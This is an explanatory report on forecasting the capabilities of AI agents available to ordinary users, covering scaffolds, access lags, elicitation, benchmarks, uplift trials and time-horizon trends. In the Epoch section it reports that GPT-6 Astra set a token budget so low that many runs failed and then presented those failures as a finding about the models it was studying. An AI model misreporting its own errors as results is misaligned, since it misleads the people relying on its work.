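# Forecasting what AI agents will let ordinary users do, and the limits of central testing

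## What user-accessible capability means and why agents change it

User-accessible capability is what a person outside the AI laboratories can do with the models, software, budget and permissions available to them on a given date. Forecasting it means estimating what a person with an ordinary budget will be able to do with AI in, say, twelve months. Government units and testing bodies need these forecasts because they must choose in advance which abilities to test for and which uses to monitor or restrict.

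What ordinary users can do depends only partly on the progress of the best models. Developers now connect models to web browsers, email accounts and other software, so the models can carry out tasks that they could only explain how to do on their own. When a better program for making these connections spreads, one person may suddenly be able to do much more, even if no laboratory has released a new model.

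### From a model to an agent

An AI model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Developers train it on very large collections of text, images and other data instead of writing its rules by hand. Training sets the model's parameters, the billions of numbers on which every output depends. People usually use a model as part of a larger system. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with more than 100 expert contributors, distinguishes the model from that system. For example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other components.

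An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a command line or an email account. The scaffold is the software that gives the model its tools, memory and instructions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) and Bengio and colleagues both reserve the word "agent" for systems that work "with little to no human oversight". That would exclude a program that asks its user before every purchase, although such a program extends what the user can do in much the same way.

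Suppose someone asks an AI to book a weekend in Lyon, with a return train and two nights in a hotel for under €300, and to enter the bookings in a calendar. A model without tools can write a plausible itinerary, but its fares come from training data and may be years old. In an agent, the scaffold passes the request to the model with standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model's first output is a command, perhaps a search for Friday trains. The scaffold runs the search and adds the results to the model's next input, the model produces another command, and the loop continues through fares, hotel pages and booking forms. At the payment page, the agent buys the tickets if it has a stored card and permission to use it. Otherwise, it stops and leaves the person a completed form. It finishes by writing the calendar entry and a short account of what it did.

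Such errands are already routine. Just Security, an online forum on law and security, lists booking appointments and buying things online among the uses of the most popular agents. But a mistake at one step can spoil all the later ones. Bengio and colleagues noted in February 2026 that a pop-up advertisement on a website could derail an entire task.

Three more terms recur in forecasts. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a standard way of scoring, so that testers can compare models or agents. The frontier is the best performance any model has reached by a given date. Laboratories don't release all their models, so a statement about the frontier is ambiguous unless it specifies whether unreleased models count. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify.

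### The five components of user-accessible capability

The glossary by Bengio and colleagues defines capabilities as the tasks a system can perform, and how competently, "in specific conditions". The five conditions that matter for an ordinary user are the model, the scaffold, the tools and permissions, the computing budget and the user's own skill. A new model usually raises the limit on what everyone with access to it can do, but each of the other four can also raise a user's limit while the model stays the same.

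The argument that the scaffold matters goes back at least to Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They reviewed techniques applied after a model's initial training, including tool use, better prompts and scaffolding. To compare techniques that help with different tasks, they estimated how much extra training compute would have produced the same improvement. For most techniques it was more than five times the original amount, and for some more than twenty times. Because the techniques were cheap, a wide range of people could develop them, which Davidson and colleagues warned would make them hard to govern. Once somebody publishes a good scaffold, as happened with the open-source agent program OpenClaw, other people can attach it to existing models.

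Those estimates concern the models of 2023, and it is unclear whether scaffolds still matter as much. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, found that agents with the best externally built scaffolds reliably beat the best models with a minimal scaffold at software engineering. The gap had narrowed in the latest results, but the institute could not tell whether scaffolds were losing their value, the benchmark had become too easy, or scaffold builders had not caught up with the newest models.

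Evidence from one laboratory suggests that a stronger model may need less help with one task and make better use of help with another. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a launch announcement, reports that earlier Claude models struggled with the video game Pokémon FireRed even with extra tools, whereas Fable 5 finished it with a minimal scaffold that supplied only images of the game. In Slay the Spire, another game, a memory file helped Fable 5 three times as much as it helped the older Claude Opus 4.8. Leaving the scaffold out of a forecast because models are improving would therefore be rash.

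Users with different permissions can do different things even when everything else is equal. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic sells Fable 5 to the public, with separate programs that screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. They pass those requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 lacks some of these barriers, and only vetted organisations can use it. Releasing a capability only to users whom the developer has identified and approved is called trusted access. Anthropic kept this arrangement in November and invited organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research to apply (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). An approved organisation gains new abilities that day without any further training of the model. A person who connects an agent to their email for the first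 time also gains new abilities in this way, on a smaller scale.

The computing budget matters because many current models do better when they can work on a problem for longer before answering. Developers charge by the token, a fragment of text often shorter than a word, and every turn of an agent's loop uses more tokens. Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens in June; Fable 5.2 costs $8 and $40. Prices fall much more steeply over longer periods. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a given level of benchmark performance falls by a factor of five to ten each year. At that rate, a job that costs $50 today would cost between $5 and $10 a year from now. The paper also notes that much of the progress at the top has come from models that are more expensive to run. A person with a fixed budget therefore gets steadily better results but may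 still fall further behind the best results available at any price.

Skill is the hardest component to measure. Bengio and colleagues observe that the benefit of AI depends on the task and on how well the user can use the tool, and that a model's accuracy alone is a poor guide to how well a person and a model perform together. Some researchers therefore measure uplift, the difference AI makes to what people achieve, by comparing people who work with AI to people who work without it. Agents may lower the skill a task requires, since the user no longer has to know the intermediate steps, but somebody still has to state the goal properly and notice when the result is wrong.

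One person's skill can also become part of the scaffold that others use. In a July 2026 post, the blogger solresol advises employees to interview the most knowledgeable people in their organisation and turn what they learn into a library of instructions for an agent. Colleagues who could not have written those instructions can then use them.

These components make it hard to judge an agent by testing its model in isolation. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) examines the assumption that a model's answers to questions reveal how an agent built on it will behave. An agent differs from a bare model in what it receives, what it can produce, how it interacts with its surroundings and how it processes information, and the assumption holds only if none of these differences changes the behaviour. The paper treats the question as unsettled. Testers try to narrow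 the gap through elicitation, which means using prompts, scaffolds, tools and computing budget to get a model's best performance. Central evaluation, in which a small number of official or contracted bodies test a model, usually takes place before release, but users keep inventing scaffolds long afterwards.

### From the laboratory to an ordinary computer

A capability usually appears first in a model that only its developer can use. It then spreads to a restricted group of outsiders, a paid public service, open-weight models and finally hardware that people own. The access lag is the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its arrival with a specified group of users. Preparation time is the part of that lag in which defenders and institutions can act.

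Anthropic's Mythos models went through the early stages within a few months. A data leak revealed the existence of such a model in March 2026 (Fortune, 2026). In April, Anthropic gave a preview to selected organisations, about 150 according to TechSpot, to look for security flaws in their own systems. Fable 5 went on public sale on 9 June. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that less than three months earlier, the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for a model of this class.

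Three days after the launch, Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under an export control directive from the US government. Access began to return on 1 July, after the Commerce Department lifted the controls (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). User-accessible capability fell during those weeks even though the models had not changed.

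A capability usually reaches the later stages through a different model from the one that first had it. Even if Anthropic never publishes the parameters of Fable 5, another developer can release a model that matches it for people to download. The AI Security Institute recently estimated that, on cybersecurity tasks, such a match arrives four to seven months later. Open weights make a capability harder to restrict. Bengio and colleagues stress that nobody can recall an open-weight model, that its safeguards are easier to remove and that people can run it where no one is monitoring.

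Someone who downloads one of the largest models still can't run it at home, because it needs racks of specialised chips. Developers shrink these models, partly through distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one's outputs. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, has found that frontier performance reaches consumer hardware within a year, while solresol's rougher estimate is 14 to 28 months.

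The order is not fixed, since a developer can publish a new model's weights on the day of its release. Solresol also adds a stage before the general-purpose frontier models, in which specialist systems use careful scaffolding to get results that a plain request to a model will produce only months later. Anyone watching for what ordinary users will soon be able to do should therefore look at specialist products as well as the laboratories.

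### Three forecasts that people confuse

A forecast about AI a year from now may concern what the best model can do, what users could do, or what users will do. In April 2026, these three differed for the task of finding flaws in software. The best model was so good at it that Anthropic would not sell it to the public, so ordinary users could not use that ability. The model's test scores had no bearing on how many people would look for flaws if they could.

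Users often do far less with AI than they could. Solresol remarks that people may not use AI tools even when they are free. Bengio and colleagues contrast coding assistants, which most software developers adopted within a few years, with medical systems that perform well in research but then need years more for regulatory approval, integration into clinics and physician training.

Each forecast also needs its own evidence. Benchmark trends and plans for new computing capacity help forecast what the best model will be able to do. Forecasting what users could do also requires evidence about release policies, prices, scaffolds and the progress of open-weight developers. Forecasting what users will do requires surveys, usage records and evidence about the habits of institutions.

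Government institutes do much of the testing behind such forecasts. The AI Security Institute has examined more than 30 frontier systems, though it warned that its trends report "should not be read as a forecast". The institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) names an American counterpart, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Independent evaluators such as METR, a non-profit that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, publish trends that others extrapolate. The Forecasting Research Institute collects probabilities from experts and practised forecasters, and the OECD has drawn up scenarios for 2030 that range from stalled progress to rapid acceleration. The laboratories know most about their own unreleased models, but they have products to sell, and outsiders can check little of what happens inside the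 laboratories.

The kind of forecast a decision needs depends largely on how many people must act before the consequences arrive. One capable attacker can do serious damage, so an official preparing hospitals for AI-assisted intrusions should ask what users could do, even if few would do it. An employment ministry needs to know what users will do, because work changes only when many firms change it. A testing body needs to forecast what the most advanced models will be able to do, since its tests must still be difficult when the next models arrive. A laboratory deciding whether to release a model needs an estimate of what outsiders could do with it once they have added their own scaffolds. Bengio and colleagues warn that policies designed for rapid deployment may come too early if uptake is slow, and that policies that assume slow adoption may prove too weak if it is fast.

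## Measuring what a user can do today

A forecast of what users will be able to do in a year needs a baseline measurement of what they can do now. Many published scores make poor baselines because they are reported without the test conditions. A score of 60% could come from one attempt by a model without tools or from the best of ten attempts by an expensive agent. An official who doesn't know which can't tell whether an ordinary user would get a similar result.

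### Choosing the user, the tasks and the conditions

A tester has to decide whether to measure what a novice, a working professional or an expert can do with an agent, since the same agent may help them differently. According to *Model Evaluation*, a report by the security company Irregular on OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3 Codex, the model gave moderately skilled operators a notable boost, while it helped highly skilled ones with specific, narrow parts of a job.

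The choice of tasks can change the result even more. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us?* compares three benchmarks of professional work as they stood in February 2026. The best score was 74% on GDPval, which consists mostly of research and writing tasks from 44 occupations. It was 30% on APEX-Agents, which covers banking, consulting and corporate law, and 4% on the Remote Labor Index, a set of freelance projects such as web design and video editing. The freelance projects take a person 29 hours on average, but task length doesn't fully explain the scores, because APEX-Agents has the shortest tasks, at about two hours each. Its designers chose tasks that are hard for models and added a lot of irrelevant information. A claim that AI can do some percentage of professional work therefore means little unless it specifies which tasks were tested.

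The record should also identify the exact product, because a developer can change what users get without changing the product's name. When Fable 5 returned to sale in the summer, it scored 54.8% on a software engineering benchmark, about ten points less than at its June launch. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed*, a post by the company behind the benchmark, attributes the drop to a new cybersecurity screen that sent a larger number of harmless coding requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. Results on professional-services tasks hardly changed, so a programmer would have noticed the difference much more than a lawyer.

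The record should also include the budget and the number of attempts, for the same reason. If an agent succeeds at a task 20% of the time, a user who makes five independent attempts has a 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, chance of at least one success. In practice the gain is usually smaller, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. The 67% figure also applies only to a user who can tell which attempt worked and can tolerate the failures. That may be true of someone looking for a flaw in a program, but it isn't true of someone buying train tickets.

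### How far elicitation moves a score

The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model scores in a plain test and what it scores when somebody works to get its best performance. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software projects, one model in 2024 solved about 33% with a simple scaffold and 62.2% with the best public one. A forecaster who took the lower figure as the model's ability would have missed almost half of the problems that people outside the laboratory could already solve with it. Davidson and colleagues had warned a year earlier that cheap techniques could produce large gains without retraining.

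A larger computing budget can have a similar effect without a new scaffold. Lyptus Research measured the time horizons of models on offensive hacking tasks. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that an agent completes with a stated probability, in this case 50%. GPT-5.3 Codex had a time horizon of 3.1 hours with a budget of two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

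Lyptus also estimated that the time horizon of the best models had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. At that pace, the improvement from 3.1 to 10.5 hours would take about ten months, so two testers who chose different budgets could disagree by most of a year about how advanced the same model was. But some of the gain may come from extra attempts. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, an online summary of the study, says the higher figure came from re-running the tasks that the model had failed. The model would pass some of those tasks on a second try even with the original budget.

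Most ordinary users could afford the larger budget. At Claude Fable 5.2's current prices, two million tokens cost between $16 and $80, depending on how many are output, and ten million cost between $80 and $400. Most people wouldn't spend that much on a single errand, but a criminal who expected to profit from a break-in might.

Testers sometimes deliberately limit how many tokens a model can use. The AI Security Institute caps its cyber tests at 2.5 million tokens and uses a simple scaffold, and it acknowledges that both choices understate what the models can do. Without the cap, the latest models succeed so often that the institute can't calculate a time horizon for them, because its longest task takes a human expert only 12 hours. The cap keeps results comparable across models, which makes them more useful for tracking a trend than for estimating what a determined user could do today.

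A baseline should give two figures wherever possible. One comes from testing the product as a typical user would, with default settings and a modest budget. The other comes from testing it with the best public scaffold and as much computing as a motivated user could plausibly pay for. The difference between them shows how much typical users could still gain without a new model.

### What a benchmark score leaves out

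Benchmarks are cheap enough to repeat for every new model, but they usually test an agent working without a person. Randomised uplift trials measure what people achieve with AI, but they are slow and expensive. Experts who grade finished work by hand can judge whether an employer or client would accept it, but they can rarely cover many tasks. The three methods often give conflicting results for the same generation of models.

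SWE-bench Verified shows how a careful benchmark can still mislead. A model receives a project's code and a description of a problem, as the project's maintainers would have seen them, and changes the code to fix the problem. Automatic tests then check that the fix works and breaks nothing else. Epoch AI estimates that between 5% and 10% of the tasks are flawed. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that some tests are too strict because the original programmers wrote them to check one particular solution, so they may reject another that works equally well.

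More seriously, the tests accept work that people would refuse. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 changes written by AI and 47 written by human programmers, without knowing which were which. The projects had already adopted all 47 human changes, but the reviewers accepted only 68% of them. METR treated that rate as the most any author could expect, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted received an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was about 24 percentage points below the automatic score. They would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

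Some rejected changes only ignored a project's style, while others failed to fix the problem or broke other code. METR does not regard the result as a fixed limit on the models. The agents had one attempt, whereas a human programmer can normally respond to comments, and better prompts might have prevented many of the rejections. An experienced programmer who gives the agent corrections could probably get closer to the benchmark score than a novice who has to trust the first answer.

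METR also found that benchmark scores rose faster than the maintainers' acceptance rate, by 9.6 points a year. If that difference held, a forecaster who extrapolated from benchmark scores would overestimate usefulness by more each year. But the evidence is weak, because the difference shrank and lost statistical significance when METR counted only models that were the best available at release.

In cybersecurity, too, a model that succeeds at separate tasks may fail at a complete operation. GPT-5.3 Codex performed strongly on individual tasks in Irregular's tests but completed none of the scenarios in CyScenarioBench, a benchmark of longer, multi-stage operations. Its performance fell when it had to coordinate many steps or make decisions under time pressure. An official who saw only the 10.5-hour time horizon might have expected it to complete some of the scenarios.

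### What people achieve with AI

In an uplift trial, researchers decide at random who may use AI, so that the most able or enthusiastic people don't all end up in the same group. Any large difference in results is then probably due to the AI. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial in a physical biology laboratory.

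The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Seventy-seven could use the web and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 had only the web. Everyone received four hours of training in using language models, then worked alone on five tasks that together represent the work of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group each result came from.

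The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five without it (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily produce. In cell culture alone, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people reached the step with AI than without it. Hong and colleagues pooled the evidence after the trial and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a moderate hindrance) to 2.62.

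The trial's results make a very large benefit to novices from those models unlikely, but they don't rule out a smaller one. Its designers had expected 18.8% of the web group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the central tasks. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds of success.

Tests of the models alone would have suggested a larger effect. By 2025, models exceeded the AI Security Institute's expert baseline on open-ended biology and chemistry questions by up to 60%. The novices couldn't make full use of that knowledge. Models often gave them incorrect genetic sequences and reagents, which a beginner may not recognise as wrong. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model, and both groups rated YouTube their most helpful resource. The heaviest user consumed 1.4 million tokens over the eight weeks,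 less than Lyptus allowed an agent for one hacking task. But people who used the models more did no better at cell culture, so a larger token budget alone would probably not have helped much.

In early 2025, METR asked 16 experienced open-source developers to choose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, and randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. That August, METR began a second study with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less, but both confidence intervals extended to a 9% slowdown.

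METR considers the new figures unreliable, largely because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks for which METR had forbidden AI. The study therefore missed many of the developers and tasks that AI would have helped most, and METR believes its estimates probably understate the benefit. Cutting pay from $150 to $50 an hour may also have made recruitment harder. Timing the work had also become difficult because developers often switched to another task while an agent was running.

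METR is considering several alternatives. More people might agree to work without AI if experiments were short, intensive and better paid. Researchers could also set the tasks themselves, so that participants can't withhold any. Another option is to assign each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI, but this would probably drive away even more of the keenest users and require more participants to detect the same effect. Surveys cost less. METR (2026) surveyed people about the speed and value they gained from AI tools around March, but warned that respondents struggle to answer complicated quantitative questions accurately.

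### Why a trial may be out of date when it appears

A trial takes months to plan, run and analyse, and developers release new models during that time. The laboratory trial started on 26 June 2025 with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3. Participants got access to GPT-5 on 7 August, about two weeks before the end, and to Claude Opus 4.1 in the final week. The paper appeared on 18 February 2026, almost eight months after the first session. By December 2026, even the newest model in the trial was more than 15 months old.

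How people use AI also changes during the same period. Participants in the laboratory trial asked models for advice, but many users now have agents. Hong and colleagues caution against applying their estimate to models with additional scaffolds and tools. METR's review of code changes has a similar limitation, because the newest model it covered, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was about six months old when the results came out.

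In the laboratory trial, novices who used leading models between June and August 2025 were no more likely to complete the central tasks than novices who had only the web. The trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit, so it does not show that AI does not help novices in the laboratory. The companies' safety classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests, were off during the trial, so a member of the public who used the ordinary products at the time might have received less help than the participants did.

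An old trial still has some value as a baseline. The results from the group without AI should stay valid longer than those from the group with it, and they show how hard the tasks are for novices. A testing body planning a new trial with current agents could use these baseline results to choose a realistic number of participants, which the original designers could not do.

### Grading real work by hand

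Experts can also give an agent a complete job and judge the result. In the Remote Labor Index, evaluators compare the agent's work with a paid professional's and decide whether a client would accept it. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects when the benchmark launched and that Fable 5 later reached 15.8%. The newer models also had stronger scaffolds, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the models themselves. For a user who can get both the model and the scaffold, the combined result is the relevant one.

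Epoch AI has applied the method to its own staff's work. In an early attempt, described in *How close is AI to taking my job?*, a researcher asked the ChatGPT Atlas browser to move an article from Google Docs to the publishing platform Substack. It transferred some of the text but handled the footnotes badly. The researcher counted a task as complete only if the result was good enough to use, and none of the tasks in that trial met the standard.

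A larger test followed in October 2026. It covered 11 tasks in areas such as graphic design, data-centre research and experiment planning (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Six models each received roughly the information a new employee would get, plus a workspace and a Google account. They had one attempt at each task and no human help. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average.

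That figure doesn't mean the models could take over 65% of the work. The requirements they met may have been the easier ones, and Epoch would have rejected or revised every product. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token budget so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as a finding about the models under study. Someone with enough expertise to notice the error could have corrected it and kept the rest, but a less experienced user might have published it.

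*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Kelly Hong, November 2026) reports on six models, including the newest from Anthropic and OpenAI. None met the standard for Epoch's employees on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. The two roughly tie on Epoch's capability index, a single score that combines many benchmarks, so an official who used that index to choose between them would have missed how much better Fable did on these tasks.

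Epoch's tasks come from one small research organisation, and another employer might set a lower standard or need different skills. The tests also ban human help, so they are a better measure of whether an agent can replace a worker than of what a worker can do with an agent. Work that fails the test may still save its user several hours. Graders could check this by recording how long it takes to correct the agent's work and how long the whole job would take by hand. METR's maintainers made similar estimates for the code changes they reviewed.

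### An example of a baseline record

The record below uses the laboratory trial. A unit preparing a forecast in December 2026 should enter the trial's result as one for mid-2025 and start a separate record for current agents, using the same headings and, if possible, the same tasks.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Do language models help novices complete biology laboratory work? |
| Dates | Trial: 26 June to 22 August 2025. Publication: 18 February 2026 |
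| User | Adults, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience and four hours of training in using language models |
| Comparison | 77 people with models and the web; 76 people with the web only |
| Tasks | Five laboratory tasks; the main result covers cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production |
| Models | Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 series; Gemini 2.5 series; OpenAI's o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.5 and GPT-4 series; GPT-5 from 7 August; Claude Opus 4.1 from 18 August |
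| Scaffold and tools | Models and web pages through a browser, plus an equipped laboratory; no scaffold built for the tasks |
| Safeguards | Safety classifiers off |
| Budget | Free choice among the permitted models; actual use from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens per person |
| Attempts and time | Unlimited attempts within 39 sessions of four hours |
| Human help | Safety training, but no technical guidance |
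| Main result | 5.2% completed the central tasks with AI; 6.6% did so without it |
| Uncertainty | The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Outside the result's scope | Later models, agents with specialised scaffolds, obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory, and joining the steps into one project |

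## Projecting the most capable models a year ahead

New abilities usually appear in the best models before they reach ordinary users, so forecasting what those users will be able to do starts with forecasting what the best models will be able to do. The simplest method extends a past trend in one measure. Other methods combine many benchmarks before extending the trend, or ask experts for probabilities where no trend exists. Most public measurements cover only released models.

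### Extending the time-horizon trend

METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It pays skilled professionals to complete tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR then runs an agent on each task six times and fits a curve showing how the agent's chance of success falls as the human time rises. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

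The doubling time is the time in which the horizon doubles. If it stays constant, the horizon after a time t is

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

where H₀ is today's horizon and d is the doubling time, in the same unit as t. If the horizon is 3 hours and the doubling time is six months, a year contains two doublings and the horizon reaches 12 hours.

The formula assumes exponential growth. METR compared an exponential with a straight line and a hyperbola for models released between 2019 and March 2025, and the exponential fitted much better. Growth could still level off, but the early part of a levelling curve looks like an exponential. Until growth slows, small differences in the data lead to very different estimates of the ceiling.

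The doubling time also depends on which years the forecaster includes. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put it at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. The full history includes more models but weights old and new ones equally, while a single year may contain only a few record-setting releases.

### Ajeya Cotra's forecast for 2026

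In January 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest horizon METR had measured, at about five hours. If the horizon kept doubling every 212 days, as it did from 2019 to 2025, it would double 1.72 times in a year and reach about 16 hours. Doubling every 118 days would take it to 43 hours, and doubling every 3.5 months would take it to 54. The projection therefore varies by more than a factor of three depending on the doubling time alone.

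In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) describes her 14 January forecast for the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. She had started from the long-run trend and raised her estimate because recent growth might be faster. Her median corresponds to a doubling time of about 161 days.

Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the suite contained few tasks long enough to test such a model, so Cotra also looked at the individual tasks. Of the 19 that would take a person more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. In early March she revised her year-end forecast to more than 100 hours.

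The higher starting point explains only part of that revision. Starting from 12 hours with ten months left, growth at the pace implied by her January median would reach about 44 hours, and even doubling every 3.5 months would reach only 87. Passing 100 hours requires faster growth than any of the three rates above.

Cotra argued that a one-hour debugging job is hard to divide among several people, but a project that takes months usually consists of many shorter tasks. An agent that could reliably do 80 hours of work might therefore make progress on much longer projects, with other agents dividing up the work and keeping records. She doubted that this would fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself be a two-month task.

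METR published its latest measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), after adding longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. A working week is about 40 hours, near the top of Cotra's January range and well below her March figure. The comparison is loose because the tasks have changed and GPT-6.2 Astra has come out since.

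### Errors in the level and errors in the trend

By May 2026, METR was warning that its suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. A large part of the problem was uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. When METR (2026) revised the suite in January, it had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and had estimated the rest. In a March analysis, METR (2026) found that correcting errors in these times might lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but it could not rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction.

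These errors affect the trend much less. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, treating the human times as uncertain, and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons could move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically wrong by as much as individual people's times differ. The doubling time could also change if METR gave harder tasks to stronger professionals, a bias that remains untested.

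A 10% error in the doubling time puts the 54-hour projection between 43 and 70 hours, while a factor of 2.3 error in the starting point puts it between 23 and 124. But with a 3.5-month doubling time, the same error in the starting point moves the date at which models reach any given horizon by only about four months. An official can therefore be more confident that models will do tasks four times as long within about seven months than that they will reach a particular number of hours by a given date.

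A trend in time horizons can look stable even if progress is easier at some task lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Difficulty for AI hardly changed between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rose steadily outside that range. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Forecasters projecting horizons of many hours should check whether the trend still holds without the models whose horizons fell within the easier range.

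A projected horizon of 54 hours doesn't mean that an agent could do a professional's job for a week. METR compares agents with people new to a project, on self-contained tasks that a program can score. It has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but at different levels, so a forecast for each field needs its own starting point.

### Predicting benchmark scores from release dates

Some officials need to forecast scores on a particular test, perhaps because a safety policy refers to it. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six methods for doing this. Two predict a benchmark score directly from either a model's release date or the computation used to train it. The other four first predict a general measure of ability from the date or the computation, then predict the benchmark score from that measure.

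They tried two general measures. One is an Elo rating, the kind of score used to rank chess players. It comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose the better of two models' answers. The other, PC-1, is the weighted combination of benchmark scores that accounts for the largest share of the differences between models.

The first step fits a straight line, z = cx + d, using only frontier models, those that no earlier or smaller model had beaten. Here x is the release date or the logarithm of training computation, and z is the general score. The second step uses all models to fit an S-shaped curve, y = σ(ez + f), where y is the benchmark score and σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ). This step uses a curve because a straight line would eventually predict scores above 100%. The curve rises slowly when a test is too hard, quickly in the middle and slowly again near 100%.

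Pimpale and colleagues tested the methods on 38 models with scores on six benchmarks. They divided the models by release date into four groups of about equal size, then predicted each group after the first by fitting each method to all the earlier groups. The table gives the typical error for frontier models on a scale from 0 to 1, so 0.082 means about eight percentage points.

| Path to the benchmark score | Error from release date | Error from training computation |
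|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.125 | 0.119 |
| Through Elo | 0.095 | 0.197 |
| Through PC-1 | 0.082 | 0.105 |

The method that used release date followed by PC-1 did best, but the researchers chose release date followed by Elo for the real forecast because nearly every public frontier model had an Elo rating, while many lacked some of the benchmark scores. They used release dates because these were known, whereas companies had largely stopped disclosing how much computation they used.

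They then predicted scores on three agent benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified, Cybench (cybersecurity challenges), and RE-Bench (machine learning research). One forecast used only results from their own simple scaffold, while the strong-elicitation forecast added the best results on public leaderboards. For January 2026, they predicted 54% on SWE-bench Verified with the simple scaffold and 87% with strong elicitation. For Cybench, they predicted 55% and 66%. For RE-Bench, they predicted 0.73, where 1 is a human expert's score, and made no strong-elicitation forecast.

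The 33-point difference on SWE-bench Verified is about three and a half times the chosen path's typical error in the backtest. A forecaster who doesn't specify the scaffold can therefore make a larger error than one who chooses a slightly worse statistical path.

The backtest gives weak support for forecasts a year ahead, because some of its test periods lasted only two months. It also used few frontier models, nearly all from a period when progress depended mainly on larger initial training runs. Pimpale and colleagues warned that newer models, which can spend more computation on each problem before answering, might improve faster than forecast.

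### Joining many benchmarks on one scale

Benchmarks often stop being useful before they can show a trend. Once the best models score close to 100%, the benchmark is saturated and its scores no longer distinguish them. A newer, harder benchmark starts a separate series of scores, and many older models are never tested on it. A capability index joins these series into one.

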